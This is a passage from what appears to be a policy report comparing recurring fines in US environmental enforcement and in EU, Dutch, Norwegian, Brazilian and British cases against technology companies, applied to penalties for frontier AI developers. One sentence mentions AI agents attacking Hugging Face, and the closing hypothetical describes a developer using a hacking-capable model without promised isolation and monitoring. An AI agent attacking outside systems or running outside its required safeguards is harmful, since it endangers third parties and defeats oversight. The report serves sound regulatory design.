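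At this rate, a violation that lasts a year could cost $45.4 million. EPA can also fine companies without going to court, but the daily maximum is $59,114 and the total cannot exceed $472,901 unless the Justice Department agrees. At the full daily rate, a fine reaches that limit on the eighth day and stops growing.

When EPA negotiates a penalty, it starts from the company's gain, estimated with its BEN model, rather than from the statutory maximum. It then adds an amount for seriousness, which depends on the pollutant, the harm, the size of the company and the length of the violation. In *Profiting from Pollution*, Atkinson puts the amount for length at $5,000 for a month, $15,000 for a year and $25,000 for two years. The second year therefore adds about $27 a day to the seriousness charge, while the statutory maximum grows by more than $124,000 a day. A longer violation also raises the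 estimated gain, but its length otherwise has little effect on the negotiated penalty.

Auditors found that most penalties from one EPA regional office over two years covered a single day at $25,000, even though the violations may have lasted for months, according to the Los Angeles Times' *State's Polluters Not Punished Severely Enough, EPA Audit Says*. Managers there had also decided not to calculate how much violators had gained from their violations.

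EPA can then reduce its figure. A cooperative company pays less for the seriousness of its violation, and EPA can discount the whole penalty if its case is weak. EPA can also waive the part of the penalty that recovers a company's gain from the violation, if collecting it would close a plant or bankrupt a company that the public has an interest in keeping open. Until recently, a company could also replace part of the penalty, dollar for dollar, with environmental projects such as cleaner school buses.

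### A copper smelter in Arizona

ASARCO's settlement over its smelter in Hayden, Arizona, shows how far negotiation can reduce a penalty. New limits on hazardous air pollutants took effect for large smelters on June 13, 2005. ASARCO claimed that its smelter emitted too little for the limits to apply, but EPA concluded in 2011 that the company had been violating them since they took effect. In November 2015, ASARCO agreed to pay $4.5 million and to spend $9 million on projects that included paving a local road and removing lead paint in nearby towns. It also had to bring the smelter into compliance, at an estimated cost of $150 million.

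| ASARCO | Amount |
|---|---|
| Statutory maximum, June 2005 to November 2015 | $139 million |
| Statutory maximum, September 2011 to November 2015 | About $56 million |
| Estimated gain from delay, September 2011 to November 2015 | $32.6 million |
| Cash penalty | $4.5 million |
| Environmental projects | $9 million |
| Gain left after penalty and projects | $19.1 million |

The cash penalty was about 3% of the $139 million maximum, or 10% with the projects included. Spread over more than ten years of violation, the cash penalty came to about $1,200 a day, while the law allowed up to $32,500 a day at first and $37,500 later.

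The $139 million maximum and the $32.6 million gain cover different periods. Atkinson counted the maximum from the day the violation began, but counted the gain only from September 2011, a date taken from EPA's records. The second row of the table applies the $37,500 rate to the shorter period. Even that smaller maximum was well above the gain, so EPA could have recovered the whole gain.

The true gain was probably much larger. ASARCO did not finish the work, which cost $229 million, until August 2019. The gain could have been as high as $185 million if ASARCO had spent nothing until the end, but it paid for the work over four years. The maximum would also have been higher, at up to $275 million.

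### What 845 cases show

Atkinson applied the same method to 845 civil court cases against factories, power plants and other fixed sources of air pollution. EPA's database records what each company had to spend to comply and what penalty it paid, but not when the violation began or ended. Atkinson therefore measured each violation from the date EPA referred the case to the Justice Department to the date of the government's complaint, which is usually close to the settlement date. This period averaged 2.7 years. The penalties include state and local ones, as well as environmental projects.

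| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Median cost of complying | $1.6 million |
| Median gain from delay | $130,000 |
| Median penalty | $400,000 |
| Cases in which the gain exceeded the penalty | 36% |
| Total cost of complying | $31.7 billion |
| Total gain from delay | $4.15 billion |
| Total penalties | $961 million |

The typical violator that EPA caught paid about three times what it had gained by breaking the law. But penalties fell short of the gain, on average, once the gain passed about $706,000, which corresponds to roughly $4.7 million in delayed spending. The median gain was 6.3 times the penalty among the quarter of cases with the highest compliance costs, and 16.7 times among the top 5%.

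The study gives the necessary increase in penalties as four times in its abstract and five times in its introduction, and the totals work out to 4.3. But multiplying every penalty by 4.3 would be a clumsy remedy, because nearly two thirds of the companies already paid at least as much as they had gained. In every case where a company gained more than it paid, the law would have allowed EPA to seek a larger penalty.

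The law required companies to make the $31.7 billion in compliance spending from the start, so that spending is not a punishment. Press releases often add it to the fine.

Some of the study's assumptions make the gains look too small. Violations usually begin long before EPA refers them to the Justice Department, and companies often finish their repairs years after settling. The calculation also treats all compliance spending as delayed, although a plant that never ran its pollution controls saved the running costs permanently.

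Other assumptions make the gains look too large. A settlement may require more than the law did, and the study counts the extra spending as if the company had owed it all along. The formula also ignores tax, whereas BEN uses after-tax figures. At a 35% tax rate, the total gain would fall to about $2.7 billion, still nearly three times the penalties.

The spending estimates are rough. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2008 that EPA staff made them using professional judgement, without any agency guidance. In one case, staff estimated a power company's future spending at $4.6 billion, based mainly on a three-page document from the company. For the total gain to equal the total penalties, however, EPA would have to have overestimated costs about fivefold overall, or companies would have to earn only 1.1% a year on the money they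 held back.

The sample includes only companies that the government took to court, so it leaves out the smaller cases that EPA settles itself. It also cannot include violations that nobody found, so the fines deterred even less than these figures suggest.

Frontier developers would probably fall at the high end of this distribution. The low estimate for the value of a month's head start, $26 million, is about 37 times the amount at which EPA's penalties began to fall short. An AI regulator would not have to copy EPA's habits, but it would face the same pressure to settle the largest cases for amounts that sound large but are too small.

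### The largest settlements

In the best-known environmental cases, the government counted violations by the barrel, car or engine instead of by the day. A federal judge found that BP's 2010 Deepwater Horizon spill put 3.19 million barrels of oil into the Gulf of Mexico. Because the judge also found gross negligence, the law allowed a penalty of up to $4,300 a barrel. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel cars in the US with software that cheated emissions tests. The truck maker Hino imported more than 105,000 engines after falsifying emissions data, and the crane maker Manitowoc imported at least 1,032 cranes whose engines had false certificates, according to EPA's *Enforcement and Compliance Assurance Annual Results Report* (2026).

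| Case | What the government counted | Approximate maximum | Civil penalty | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASARCO | Days | $139 million | $4.5 million | 3% |
| Volkswagen | Cars | $22 billion | $1.45 billion | 7% |
| Hino | Engines | $6.2 billion | $525 million | 8% |
| BP | Barrels | $13.7 billion | $5.5 billion | 40% |
| Manitowoc | Engines | $61 million | $42.6 million | 70% |

The Hino and Manitowoc maximums use $59,114 an engine, the highest rate that could apply. Some of the engines probably fell under an older limit of $37,500, so the companies may have paid a larger share of their true maximums.

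BP settled after the judge had ruled on its negligence and on the amount of oil spilled, so the government ran little risk of losing and BP had little left to bargain with. A company that settles before anyone has proved the facts can expect a larger discount. Manitowoc probably paid a high share of its maximum penalty because that maximum was small. A large manufacturer can pay $61 million, but few officials would try to collect $22 billion from a carmaker.

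Five cases are weak evidence, especially because the civil penalty was only part of what some of these companies paid. Volkswagen also paid a $2.8 billion criminal fine and agreed to spend up to $14.7 billion on buying back cars and offsetting pollution. Hino paid a criminal fine of more than $521 million and forfeited another $1 billion. Still, drafters have reason to doubt that a larger multiplier will bring a proportionally larger payment. Doubling the daily rate doubles the maximum penalty, but it may mostly widen the gap between that maximum and what the company pays.

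### Why the government settles

Repairs are worth more to the public than fines. After settlements in which the violator had profited, EPA expected average yearly cuts of 15,409 tons of sulphur dioxide and 4,389 tons of nitrogen oxides. Atkinson values the average cut at between $67 million and $346 million a year, so each month the cuts are delayed costs the public at least $5.6 million. The average penalty in the study was $1.1 million. If a government lawyer held out for ten times that sum, within two months the pollution would cost the public more than the Treasury gained.

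Staff time and the risk of losing also affect what polluters pay. GAO noted that the Justice Department conducts the court cases and does not have to follow EPA's proposed penalty. An executive order directs the department to try to settle before it sues, where feasible.

The government seems to have long traded fines for repairs. Adjusted for inflation, the penalties EPA reported fell from $240.6 million in 1998 to $137.7 million in 2007, while the estimated spending it required of violators rose from $4.4 billion in 1999 to $10.9 billion in 2007. In fiscal 2025, EPA obtained $6.4 billion in compliance commitments, about ten times the civil penalties.

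Each of these bargains can be sensible by itself and still make later fines less of a deterrent, because companies that have not yet broken the law see that a violator can delay an expense and then pay little extra. A developer that released a model without a required test could expect the same treatment. The regulator would want the model withdrawn or the test finished, and might give up most of the accumulated fine to get that within days.

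A consent decree keeps some pressure on the company after it signs, because it usually contains stipulated penalties, which the company agrees in advance to pay if it misses a deadline or breaks another term. These penalties often run by the day, at a rate that rises after two weeks and again after a month. They are the nearest thing in US environmental practice to an escalating daily fine, and they avoid some of the usual arguments because the company has already accepted the penalty schedule.

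Companies still contest these penalties. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA Needs to Improve Its Recording and Reporting of Fines and Penalties* (2010) describes a company that disputed $2.8 million in such penalties under a Clean Air Act decree. The company did not have to pay until the dispute ended, though the penalties kept accruing. EPA's finance office had not recorded the debt.

An AI regulator could make the same trade more carefully. It could forgive part of the past fine in exchange for immediate withdrawal of the model, and set a much higher daily rate in the settlement for any repeat violation. Daily fines should keep accruing during negotiations, since a developer that profits from every extra week has a reason to negotiate slowly.

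### How much of the money arrives

EPA publishes the penalties it assesses in its orders and settlements, but it has been much less open about how much it collects. The best figures come from the inspector general's audit of fiscal 2004 to 2008.

| Civil penalties, fiscal 2004 to 2008 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Reported by EPA | $724 million |
| Billed | $694 million |
| Still unpaid in April 2009, with interest and charges | $280 million |
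| Part of the unpaid sum from three default judgments | $230 million |

Polluters had paid roughly 60% of the billed amount. The auditors could not explain the $30 million gap between the reported and billed amounts because the two databases had no field in common.

The three default judgments account for most of the shortfall. A court can award the full statutory maximum when a defendant never appears, and such defendants often have nothing to pay with. EPA considered all $230 million uncollectible, so some of the few violators fined the maximum paid none of it. Excluding those judgments, violators had paid nearly 90% of the amount billed.

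The leading AI developers are so rich that the government would probably lose far more money by negotiating their fines down than by failing to collect them. Collection could be a bigger problem with a start-up that has spent its investors' money.

In 2008, GAO recommended that EPA make clear that its penalty totals were assessments, not collections. Two years later, the inspector general asked for collection figures, and EPA agreed to the inspector general's recommendations. Yet the penalty table in EPA's fiscal 2025 results still covers only assessments, so it doesn't show how much of the $652 million reached the Treasury.

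The assessed totals have other problems. GAO found that EPA left out the share of a penalty that goes to states, which may be why EPA's table counts $449 million for Hino when the company agreed to pay $525 million. The table also gives the same total, $454.65 million, for 2018 and 2019, which is almost certainly a mistake. A single case can also make up most of a year's total, as Hino did in 2025 with 69%. When the Environmental Integrity Project (2022), an advocacy group, excluded BP, Volkswagen and four other companies, it found that average civil penalties from 2018 to 2021 were at least 28% lower than from 2002 to 2017, after adjusting for inflation.

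An AI statute could avoid these problems by requiring the regulator to publish the maximum penalty, the estimated gain, the agreed penalty and the amount received in each case. Developers and the public would also see whether the discounts were smaller than developers had hoped.

### Fewer lawsuits since January 2025

EPA calls fiscal 2025 a strong year because it concluded 2,127 civil cases, the most in nine years. But only 49 of them were court cases, the fewest in its ten-year table, and the large daily maximums apply in court.

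The Justice Department filed 16 civil suits against polluters in the year after President Trump's second inauguration, compared with 67 in President Biden's first year and 86 in the first year of Trump's first term, according to the Environmental Integrity Project's *Declining Environmental Enforcement in Trump's Second Term* (2026). Courts approved 40 settlements, 33 of them in cases begun under earlier administrations.

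PEER's *US Government Records Reveal Dangerous Trend Threatening Public Health* reports one major Clean Air Act consent decree between January 2025 and January 2026, compared with 22 in Biden's first year. PEER is an advocacy group too, but EPA's own count of court cases also fell.

Cynthia Giles, who ran EPA's enforcement office under President Obama, calculated that the Biden administration was responsible for 93% of the civil penalties in EPA's fiscal 2025 results and 99% of those from court cases, according to Bloomberg Government's *EPA Touts Environmental Enforcement It Says Surpasses Biden*. The fiscal year began almost four months before the change of president, and large cases take years to finish.

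EPA settled 1,648 cases without going to court between Trump's inauguration and the end of September 2025, 35% more than in the same months under Biden. Nearly 40% of them concerned chemical accident plans or drinking water systems. Only half included a penalty, down from 59%, and inflation-adjusted penalties in these cases fell 16%, to $40.9 million.

New policies may keep penalties low. Since March 2025, EPA staff have needed a political appointee's approval for any action that would "unduly burden" energy production. A December 2025 memo requires similar approval for most outside audits and extra monitoring in settlements, and it bans the environmental projects that companies like ASARCO used to offer. The ban could raise cash penalties, since companies can no longer offer projects in place of cash, but only if EPA insists on the money.

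Past settlements may be less secure as well. The Justice Department has argued that an executive order can override the requirements of a 2020 consent decree, according to Earthjustice's *Zeldin Wants You to Think His EPA Is Serious About Environmental Enforcement*. A company that expects a later government to release it from a decree has less reason to make expensive repairs.

Statutory maximums did not fall during any of this, but a company's expected penalty depends on whether the government will sue. The FRONTIER Act's fine for disobeying an emergency order has the same weakness, because only the US attorney general can bring that case. Letting state attorneys general sue as well, as the bill does for most other duties, would keep the fine enforceable if the federal government became less willing to sue. Letting private groups sue, as the polluter's neighbours did in the Laidlaw case,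 would do the same.

### Taking away the discretion to reduce a fine

California and New Jersey have tried to limit bargaining over water pollution penalties. New Jersey's Clean Water Enforcement Act of 1990 set minimums of $1,000 for each serious violation and $5,000 for each violation by the worst repeat offenders. It also stops officials from settling for less than half of the penalty they first assess.

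Since 2000, California has required a fine of at least $3,000 for each serious violation. Lawmakers later applied the rule to late monitoring reports, with another $3,000 for every full 30 days of delay. That works out to about $100 a day, which polluters cannot negotiate down.

California lawmakers softened the rule for late reports after some dischargers that had not exceeded any pollution limit ran up large fines for missing forms. A discharger with no earlier warning can now owe one fine for each late report, instead of one for every 30 days, if it files promptly after notice and shows that it stayed within its limits. The state also lets small, poor communities spend the money they owe in fines on repairs to their sewage plants.

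Officials who cannot reduce a fine can still fail to impose it. California's water boards built up a large backlog of violations for which they had not imposed the required minimum fine, and the state board began a drive in 2008 to clear it. China's inspectors avoided imposing daily fines in a similar way.

The effect of these laws on pollution is hard to measure because each state applied its minimums to every permit holder at once, leaving no comparison group. The research on paper mills gives some reason for optimism, because being fined mattered more there than the size of the fine. But the mills' regulator could see nearly every violation, and a fixed minimum works best when that is true.

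Automatic fines for frontier developers would most obviously suit late paperwork, with a short grace period for a first offence to avoid repeating California's early mistakes.

Fixed minimums are harder to justify for unsafe models, because cases vary so much and a regulator needs something to offer in exchange for a quick withdrawal. New Jersey's limit on discounts may suit them better. A developer fined $1 million a day for 100 days would face a maximum of $100 million. If it settled for the same share of the maximum as ASARCO did, it would pay about $3 million, whereas a 50% limit on discounts would require at least $50 million. The limit has to apply to the statutory rate multiplied by the number of days, because officials could otherwise assess a low fine and discount it only slightly. A second minimum, equal to the developer's estimated gain, would matter if the daily rate proved too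 low.

These limits give a developer more reason to fight in court, since it cannot get a large discount by settling. Officials who think the minimum fine is too harsh may also not bring the case. Letting a judge go below the minimum for reasons given in writing would leave some flexibility but take it out of private negotiations.

### Losses beyond the fine

A small fine could still deter if customers and investors also punished the company. In their 2005 study of polluters, Karpoff and colleagues compared the fall in a company's market value after news of a violation with its fines, damages and clean-up costs. The two were about equal, so investors seem to have marked companies down only for the legal costs.

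Karpoff and other colleagues later found the opposite for accounting fraud, where companies' reputational losses were more than seven times their legal penalties. The likely reason is that fraud harms investors, whose money the company needs again, whereas pollution mostly harms people who buy nothing from the polluter.

Volkswagen is harder to classify because it deceived its own customers. Its shares lost about a third of their value within days of EPA's announcement in September 2015. But its fines, buybacks and other costs eventually exceeded $30 billion, roughly the market value it had lost, so even that fall may have mostly reflected expected legal costs.

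An unsafe AI model could harm customers, who can cancel their contracts, or outsiders, as pollution does. OpenAI's revenue still grew strongly in the quarter when its agents attacked Hugging Face. One quarter is a short test, and new models were attracting customers at the same time, but this growth gives drafters no reason to set a lower fine in the hope that customers will punish unsafe conduct by leaving.

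## How large technology companies responded to recurring fines

Frontier developers are more like Apple or Microsoft than a copper smelter because they sell software, have plenty of cash, and can afford to fight an order for years. Regulators have fined technology companies by the day or week since 2005, and several of the companies continued the disputed conduct for months.

There are only a handful of such cases, and they are well known partly because the companies resisted. A company that complies before the first payment is due never accumulates a fine that could be reported. The cases can show how a rich company behaves while a fine accumulates, but they can't establish that the fine caused what the company did next.

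### Apple and the Dutch dating apps

Apple required dating apps in the Dutch App Store to take payments through its system and barred them from pointing customers to another way to pay. In August 2021 ACM, the Dutch competition and consumer regulator, ordered Apple to change its terms within two months or pay €5 million a week, up to €50 million. Apple asked a court to block the order. On December 24, 2021, the court let the parts about payment systems and outside links stand but suspended a third part about the size of Apple's commission.

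Apple told the regulator, ACM, in mid-January 2022 that it had complied. ACM found that dating apps could still only express an "interest" in using another payment system, and that Apple seemed to make them choose between using such a system and linking to one outside the app. The first €5 million fine fell due on January 24. In February, ACM also objected to Apple's requirement that developers build a new app.

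By late February Apple owed five payments. Margrethe Vestager, then the European Commission's digital chief, said Apple "essentially prefers paying periodic fines" to obeying, according to Lincoln Daily News' *EU's Vestager says tech giants may prefer fines to compliance, cites Apple*. At one payment a week, the tenth and last fell due on March 28. That day ACM announced that it would assess a new proposal from Apple, and it spent the next few months consulting dating-app companies and independent experts. In June ACM accepted Apple's changes and said that the penalties had reached €50 million and that it no longer needed to impose a new order.

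These fines were tiny relative to Apple's revenue. Apple was taking in more than $330 million a day in Europe, according to Pixel Envy's *Margrethe Vestager Says Tech Giants May Prefer Fines to Compliance*, so each weekly fine was about 0.25% of its European revenue for that week. Apple's European revenue covered the full €50 million in about four hours. The weekly fine was under 0.1% of its worldwide revenue, which was roughly $1 billion a day.

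Apple continued to contest the order after paying. ACM rejected its objections in July 2023, and Apple appealed. In June 2025 the District Court of Rotterdam upheld almost all of the original order and ruled that Apple would not get the €50 million back. According to ACM, the court also lifted the suspension on commissions, giving Apple six weeks to change them or risk another €5 million a week, again up to €50 million.

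In July 2025 ACM postponed the deadline for that second round until April 2026, because Apple was already discussing its fees with the European Commission. In March 2026 ACM postponed it again, until six weeks after the highest Dutch administrative court rules on Apple's appeal. By then the order was more than four years old, and Apple had paid no penalties over the commission.

### When a fine becomes a price

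Vestager's remark echoes a well-known experiment. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, in *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), studied ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where teachers had to wait when parents collected their children late. After the researchers had counted late pick-ups for four weeks, six centres began charging 10 shekels, about $2.70, when a parent was more than ten minutes late. The other four changed nothing. Late pick-ups at the six centres rose over the next few weeks and settled at about twice the old level. When the centres dropped the fine, parents kept coming late.

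Gneezy and Rustichini offered two explanations. Parents may have felt that arriving late took advantage of a teacher's goodwill, until the fine turned the extra time into a service they could buy. Or they may not have known what would happen if they were late too often, and the 10-shekel fine showed them that the worst penalty was small. The experiment covered only ten centres in one city, and the fine was under 1% of the monthly fee, so the results are weak evidence about large fines.

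The second explanation, that a fine tells people what penalty to expect, carries over to companies more easily. Before August 2021 Apple could only guess what the Dutch regulator might do. The order then set a specific fine and capped the total. The first explanation, that a fine weakens a social obligation, may also apply. Frontier developers follow some safety practices because their staff and peers expect it, and a modest fine for skipping a test could let managers treat the test as optional. Nobody has studied this in AI companies, but it is consistent with the finding that petty sanctions may have increased discharges at US chemical plants.

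It seems unlikely that Apple was simply buying the right to keep its Dutch terms. For those terms to be worth €5 million a week at a 30% commission, Dutch users would have had to spend about €870 million a year inside dating apps, or nearly €50 for every person in the country. Even this calculation overstates Apple's gain, because it assumes that Apple would have lost its whole commission by complying. The part of the order in force did not stop Apple from charging a commission, and Apple told developers that it would still take 27% if they used another payment system.

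Apple was almost certainly protecting something larger than its Dutch dating revenue. Other governments were considering similar rules at the time, and a quick surrender in the Netherlands would have given them a model. Litigation strategy explains Apple's conduct better than the idea that it treated the fines as a price. Apple made a series of offers, each conceding a little more, and contested the order in court throughout, which it would have had little reason to do if it regarded the fines as a price. It also stood to get the money back if it won.

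Apple made the proposal that satisfied the regulator only as the final instalment fell due, when holding out any longer might have brought a new order. This timing still supports the view that Apple treated the fines as a price. Apple has not explained itself, so its motive is hard to prove, but I think it probably accepted €50 million as the cost of a few more months while its lawyers worked.

If companies treat recurring fines as a cost of doing business, lawmakers should raise the rate. If they are instead waiting for a court to rule, an early ruling and a clear rule on refunds may matter as much as the rate.

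### Microsoft and the European Commission

Microsoft resisted for much longer under a much heavier fine. In 2004 the European Commission fined it €497 million and ordered it to give rivals the technical information their server software needed to work with Windows. The Commission considered the documentation Microsoft supplied unusable, so in November 2005 it threatened a daily fine of up to €2 million from mid-December.

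The European Commission usually imposes periodic penalties in two decisions. It first sets a daily maximum and a start date, and later fixes the sum the company owes. In July 2006 it fined Microsoft €280.5 million, or €1.5 million for each of 187 days. It also raised the maximum to €3 million a day from the end of that month. Microsoft delivered the missing documentation by late November.

The dispute then moved to price. Microsoft had been asking rivals for 2.98% of their product revenue for the information alone, and more for a patent licence. The Commission considered these rates unreasonable, and in February 2008 it fined Microsoft another €899 million for 488 days, or about €1.8 million a day. This was the largest penalty it had ever imposed on one company. In 2012 the EU's General Court upheld the decision but cut the sum to €860 million, because the Commission had told Microsoft in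 a 2005 letter that it could keep some of its restrictions for a while.

The daily fines were about 1.5% of Microsoft's daily worldwide revenue in the first period and 1.7% in the second, roughly 20 times the share Apple faced in the Netherlands. The law set no limit on the total. Yet Microsoft was in breach for 675 days, and the €1.14 billion it owed for them equalled about 11 days of its revenue.

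A court ruling seems to have ended the standoff. On September 17, 2007, the EU's Court of First Instance rejected Microsoft's challenge to the 2004 decision, and five weeks later Microsoft agreed to provide the information for a flat fee of €10,000. The pressure had some effect before the judgment, since Microsoft had made a smaller concession that May by cutting its prices within Europe after the Commission formally objected.

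Of these disputes, Microsoft's also came closest to involving escalating fines. The Commission raised the maximum daily fine from €2 million to €3 million, and Microsoft delivered the documentation within five months. This is only one case, and Microsoft could have been close to finishing anyway.

### Meta in Norway

Norway's daily fine against Meta was so small that it can't have mattered much financially. In July 2023 the country's data protection authority banned Meta for three months from targeting advertising at people based on their behaviour without their consent. From August 14 it fined Meta 1 million kroner a day, about $100,000, or 0.03% of Meta's daily revenue. Meta asked the Oslo District Court to stop the order and lost in September. If the fine ran until the ban expired on November 3, it totalled 82 million kroner, or about half an hour of Meta's revenue.

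Meta did begin asking European users that autumn either to consent to the advertising or to pay for a subscription. The daily fine does not explain this change well. Meta had announced on August 1, two weeks before the fine began, that it intended to switch to consent. In July the EU's highest court had rejected much of Meta's legal argument. At the end of October, European data protection authorities agreed at Norway's request to extend the ban to the whole European Economic Area.

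The Norwegian case illustrates that last step. The regulator in Norway, a country of 5.5 million people, could not fine Meta enough to matter, but its order could start a procedure that put Meta's advertising across Europe at risk.

### X in Brazil

Brazil's Supreme Court combined fines with a nationwide block of X, formerly Twitter. Justice Alexandre de Moraes ordered the block on August 30, 2024, after X refused to remove accounts that the court linked to disinformation and hate speech. X also had no legal representative in the country. It had 22 million active users in Brazil, according to Firstpost's *X back in Brazil* (2024).

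In September, an update to X's app let some Brazilians use the platform again despite its suspension. The court responded by fining X R$5 million a day, about $900,000, as reported in JURIST's *Brazil Supreme Court fines X over noncompliance with suspension order* (2024). X doesn't publish its revenue, but if it earned about $3 billion a year, the fine equaled roughly a tenth of its daily revenue, a far larger share than any other fine in this group.

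The fine ran only briefly. *Elon Musk Backs Down in his Feud with Brazilian Courts* (Currence, 2024) gives the final additional charge as R$10 million, or two days at the full rate, on top of R$18.3 million from earlier orders. The court had also frozen the accounts of Starlink, the satellite internet service owned by Elon Musk's SpaceX, and ordered money transferred from them to cover X's debts.

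X then met all the court's demands by paying the fines, appointing a representative and blocking the accounts (Global Voices, *Brazil's Supreme Court lifts suspension of X after Musk backs down*, 2024). The court restored access on October 8, after 39 days and R$28.6 million (about $5.1 million) in fines (Brazil Reports, *X unblocked in Brazil following payment of fines*, 2024).

It is unclear how much the block, the daily fine and the seizure of a sister company's money each contributed to X's surrender, because all three came within three weeks. X had ignored the earlier fines and gave in after losing the market, but the daily fine and the seizure came at almost the same time as its surrender.

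### The EU's 5% power in 2025 and 2026

The EU's newer platform laws allow far larger recurring fines than the Dutch or Norwegian ones. Under the Digital Markets Act, which governs competition on the largest platforms, the Commission can impose daily fines of up to 5% of a company's average daily worldwide turnover (Stanciuc, 2026, *Google fined €890M in its first Digital Markets Act penalty*). The Digital Services Act, which governs how platforms deal with illegal and harmful content, has the same ceiling. For Google's parent, Alphabet, 5% would be about $56 million a day.

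The Commission seems so far only to have threatened periodic penalties under the Digital Markets Act (DMA). In April 2025 it fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million and warned that periodic penalties could follow if they did not comply within 60 days (Fortune, 2025). Apple changed its terms at the end of June, around the deadline, and kept negotiating. In August 2026 it announced new fees for the whole EU from October 1, dropping a charge on each installation and cutting its standard commission on in-app purchases from 30% to 26%, according to *Apple caves on EU App Store fees to end the DMA fight* (Stanciuc, 2026). Apple said this resolved its disagreements with the Commission, almost 16 months after the fine.

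In July 2026, the European Commission issued Google two fines totalling €890 million, for favouring its own services in search results and for restricting app developers. It again allowed 60 days before periodic penalties could begin. Google had already begun testing changes, and *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026) describes some of them as substantial progress. Foo wrote in *Google hit with $1 billion EU fine* that the company was likely to avoid further fines.

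*EU-Rekordstrafen* (Trunzik, 2026) reports that the one-time fine was 0.25% of Google's revenue and 0.76% of its profit. At the maximum daily rate, the Commission could have charged the same amount in about 18 days, so the unused recurring fine was the more serious threat.

The European Commission has also imposed one-time fines under the Digital Services Act, including €120 million on X in December 2025 and €550 million on the Chinese marketplace AliExpress in July 2026. *La Comisión Europea multa con 550 millones a AliExpress* (Chávarri, 2026) attributes the AliExpress fine to the company's failure to police sales of unsafe and illegal products.

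Companies also seem to treat daily fines and one-time fines differently. When the Commission fined Google €2.42 billion in 2017 over its shopping service, it also threatened daily fines of 5% of daily turnover if Google did not comply within 90 days. Google changed how it displayed shopping results by the deadline, but fought the one-time fine for seven years until it lost in September 2024. Gregersen (2026), in *Bliver EU’s milliardbøder til techgiganterne nogensinde betalt?*, followed up on four EU fines on technology companies and learned from the Commission that companies had paid two and the other two were not yet final.

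On this evidence, a large daily fine can push a company to change before the fine is imposed, but the pressure can ease after the first partial change. Once Apple had offered some changes in June 2025, it could negotiate for another year without daily fines, and the Dutch regulator suspended its own penalty because of the same talks. A frontier developer could delay in the same way by proposing a new test every few months, which is one more reason to keep counting days toward the fine during negotiations.

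### Britain's daily fines

Britain has used daily fines more often than the EU, with worse results. Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces the Online Safety Act and can impose a daily fine on top of a one-time fine. Its best-known target is 4chan, an American message board. In October 2025, after the site ignored two requests for information, Ofcom fined it £20,000 plus £100 a day for up to 60 days, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into 4chan and its compliance with duties to protect its users* (2025).

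In March 2026 Ofcom fined 4chan another £520,000 for missing age checks, an inadequate risk assessment and incomplete terms of service. If 4chan did not comply by April 2, it would also owe £800 a day until June 1 at the latest. The daily fines could total at most £48,000, less than a tenth of the one-time fines. Help Net Security's *4chan shrugs off UK regulator, refuses to pay £520,000 in fines* reports that 4chan refused to pay the £520,000, so the extra £48,000 was unlikely to change its mind.

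The end date also weakens the deterrent, because a site that waits until June 2 owes nothing for further delay unless Ofcom starts again. Ofcom set a similar limit for AVS Group, a pornography company that had not supplied a list of its sites. The company's fine of £300 a day was capped at 60 days, or £18,000.

Collecting the fines has also gone badly. By October 6, 2026, Ofcom had imposed 31 fines on 11 providers, worth more than £7 million. Only two providers had paid, and their £135,000 was less than 2% of the total, according to *Online Safety Act* (Griffiths, 2026), a letter from Ofcom's head of online safety to a parliamentary committee. Ofcom's chief executive told another committee that month that, of the nine providers that had not paid, four had blocked British visitors and three were running unchanged (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case*).

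Most of these companies are small and foreign. According to Ofcom's *What happens when a company doesn’t pay a fine* (2026), Ofcom can ask a court to make internet providers block a site that is still breaking the law, but not solely because it hasn't paid a fine. A site can therefore comply or leave Britain and still not pay. Ofcom wants Parliament to change this. Fines have coincided with some compliance. One pornography site introduced age checks, and Ofcom (2026) fined it £700,000 for not having had them earlier and £30,000 for not answering an information request.

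Griffiths expects larger companies to pay fines more readily, since they usually have British assets that a court can seize. The leading American AI developers have such assets. A developer that publishes its model weights from a country that won't enforce a foreign judgment is in a position closer to 4chan's.

### What differed between the cases

| Case | Rate | Share of worldwide revenue | Limit on the total | Days or weeks charged | Recurring fine owed | Other pressure |
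|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2005–06 | €1.5 million a day | 1.5% | None | 187 days | €280.5 million | Pending court case |
| Microsoft, 2006–07 | €1.8 million a day | 1.7% | None | 488 days | €860 million after appeal | Defeat in court |
| Apple, Netherlands, 2022 | €5 million a week | Under 0.1% | €50 million | 10 weeks | €50 million | Possible new order |
| Meta, Norway, 2023 | 1 million kroner a day | 0.03% | Ban expired after three months | Up to 82 days | Up to 82 million kroner | Europe-wide ban |
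| X, Brazil, 2024 | R$5 million a day | About 10%, estimated | None | 2 days | R$10 million | Nationwide block |
| 4chan, Britain, 2026 | £800 a day | Unknown | About £48,000 | Up to 60 days | Up to £48,000 | Possible block |

Companies that paid a larger share of revenue did not reliably comply sooner. Microsoft's fine was about 20 times Apple's as a share of revenue, yet Microsoft took nearly ten times as long to comply. This is consistent with the deterrence condition, because Microsoft's position in server software was worth far more to it than Dutch dating apps were to Apple. In every case except Brazil the fine was under 2% of revenue, so nobody has tested how a large technology company responds to paying 5% a day for months.

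Microsoft's fine had no cap and still failed to bring a quick result, so removing a cap is not enough by itself. Still, the Dutch and British caps had a visible drawback, because the company in each case knew in advance the most that delay could cost.

Losing market access, or the threat of it, seems to have influenced the companies most. X gave in within six weeks of losing access to Brazil, and Meta changed its advertising as a Europe-wide ban approached. The only fine that escalated automatically was the one a US judge imposed on Twitter in 2023, which lasted three days.

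Unlike a daily fine, a block sends a company's customers to its rivals while the dispute continues. Bluesky, a competitor of X, gained more than 2 million users, most of them Brazilian, in the first week of Brazil's block on X. For the same reason, a suspension order would probably hurt an AI developer in a race with its rivals more than a daily fine would. But Brazil's block also cut off 22 million people who had broken no rule, and a court will hesitate longer before cutting off businesses that run on a developer's model.

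## Testing a complete schedule on a frontier developer

Suppose a developer with Anthropic's revenue, about $185 million a day, trains a model that is unusually good at hacking. The developer has promised in its safety framework that staff will not use such a model until the company has cut it off from the internet and can monitor everything it does. Staff start using the model anyway, to write code and run experiments for the next model. Thirty days later, an auditor reports that both safeguards are missing. Installing them would take months, and the developer keeps the model running in the meantime.

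Under the U.S. House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act, this would be a violation even though the model never leaves the company, because a large developer must comply with its own framework, which has to cover decisions about using a model internally. The maximum fine would be $1 million a day.

### What four schedules would charge

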